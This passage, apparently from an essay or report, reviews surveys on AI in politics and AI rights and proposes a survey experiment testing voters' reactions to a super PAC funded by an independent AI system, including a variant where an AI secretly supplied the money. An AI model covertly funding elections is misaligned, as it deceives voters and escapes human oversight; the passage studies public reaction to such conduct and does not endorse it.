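| A voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and text messages | 51% | 46% |

Disclosure made little difference to opinion of fake videos, so an AI donor might not gain much goodwill by spending openly. But a fake video is still fake with a notice attached, and a truthful AI donor wouldn't be deceiving anyone in this way. Fundraising emails are a better comparison because they need not mislead the reader, and opinion on them was much more evenly divided.

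The survey measured what people found acceptable rather than how they would vote. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) did ask about support for a candidate whose campaign used AI to write materials such as advertisements and canvassing scripts. 45% said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 44% said it would make no difference and 11% said they would be more likely to. However, Graham and Coppock showed that this kind of question is unreliable, and it asked about a campaign's use of AI rather than donations of AI-owned money.

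Surveys about AI rights come closer to measuring whether people think an AI should have a place in politics. In the Sentience Institute's November survey, 31% supported legal rights for sentient AI, according to Gault. Since 2021, the share who thought sentient AIs deserved respect had fallen from 75% to 64%, and support for standards to protect their welfare from 59% to 51%. The institute wants people to extend moral concern to AI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this decline.

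An earlier survey of 1,270 internet users, *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), also found opposition to most rights for AI and robots. Of the several approaches tested for changing people's minds, the most effective was giving examples of other non-humans that already have legal rights, including corporations and the Whanganui River in New Zealand. A defender of AI-owned money could similarly ask why a company may spend money on elections if an AI system may not. Given public dislike of corporate money in politics, some people might respond by opposing both kinds of spending.

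People who use AI for emotional support might be more sympathetic. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports that, among 353 such users, 38% favoured limited legal rights for some very advanced AIs, 8% thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to humans', and 34% opposed any legal rights. The Sentience Institute asked a different question, so the results don't show that these users are unusual. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the institute, told Gault that he expected a growing divide between people who cared about AI and people who flatly opposed it. If he is right, an AI donor might attract some voters and repel others.

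Experts also expect AI rights to remain a minority cause. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed specialists about what the public would think ten years after the creation of the first digital mind, meaning a computer system with subjective experiences. The median forecast was for 50% of citizens to support basic protection from harm and 30% to support civil rights beyond that. The forecasters disagreed a great deal, and nobody has experienced the situation they were asked about.

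None of these questions quite covers political spending. Someone could want to protect an AI from cruelty without letting it fund a senator. An AI donor also wouldn't have to be sentient, since corporations can spend money on elections and nobody thinks they have feelings. No published survey appears to have asked whether an AI system should be allowed to spend its own money on elections, or how people would treat the candidates who benefited.

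### An experiment that would test the reaction directly

A researcher could answer much of this by changing only the donor. Respondents would read about a primary in their own party, so that rejecting a candidate wouldn't mean helping the other party. One candidate, always with the same biography and the same plan to lower the price of medicines, would have $10 million of support from a super PAC. The researcher would randomly choose where that money came from:

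| Donor | What respondents would read about the $10 million |
|---|---|
| Billionaire | One billionaire gave it |
| AI company | A company that develops AI gave it |
| AI system | An AI system earned it and decided to give it, and no person or company controls the system's money |
| Union | A labor union gave it |
| Small donors | About 200,000 people gave an average of $50 each |

A control group would read nothing about the donor. Everyone else would also read that the donor supported the candidate because of the plan for medicines. Without this stated reason, people might imagine that the union wanted higher wages and the AI wanted more power, and the experiment would mix their reactions to the donor with their guesses about its aims.

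Respondents would then choose between the candidate and an opponent, who would be the same in every version. The extra penalty for an AI donor would be

extra penalty = P(vote for candidate | billionaire) − P(vote for candidate | AI system)

If 46% chose the candidate with the billionaire's money and 40% chose the one with the AI system's money, the extra penalty for AI money would be six percentage points. Comparing the AI system with the AI company would show whether people minded an independent AI more than the businesses that build AI. Comparing both with the union and small donors would show whether people disliked any large sum of political money.

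The study would need about 9,400 people, or 1,570 in each of its six groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 26,000 people in total.

Respondents might not believe that the AI was acting independently. The researcher should ask a small test group who they think really controls the money and rewrite the description until most of them understand that the AI does. The researcher should not ask this in the main experiment and then drop everyone who answers incorrectly. People who accept that an AI can be independent may also feel differently about AI, so the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

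A few additions would test the rest of the optimistic argument. The researcher could tell some respondents that the donor gave $1 million and others that it gave $100 million, to see whether the penalty grows faster for an AI than for a billionaire. Another group could first read that a billionaire had provided the money and then learn that an AI had secretly supplied it, which would show how much worse hidden AI money looks than open AI money. The researcher could also show most respondents an advertisement for the candidate and compare them with people who saw neither the advertisement nor the donor's name, to find out whether an AI's support could leave a candidate worse off than no support.

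Nobody in the experiment would have already voted in an election with an AI donor, so their first reaction might be unusually hostile, or they might not take the idea seriously. Repeating the experiment every year or two, with the same wording and new respondents, would show whether the penalty shrinks as the idea becomes familiar.
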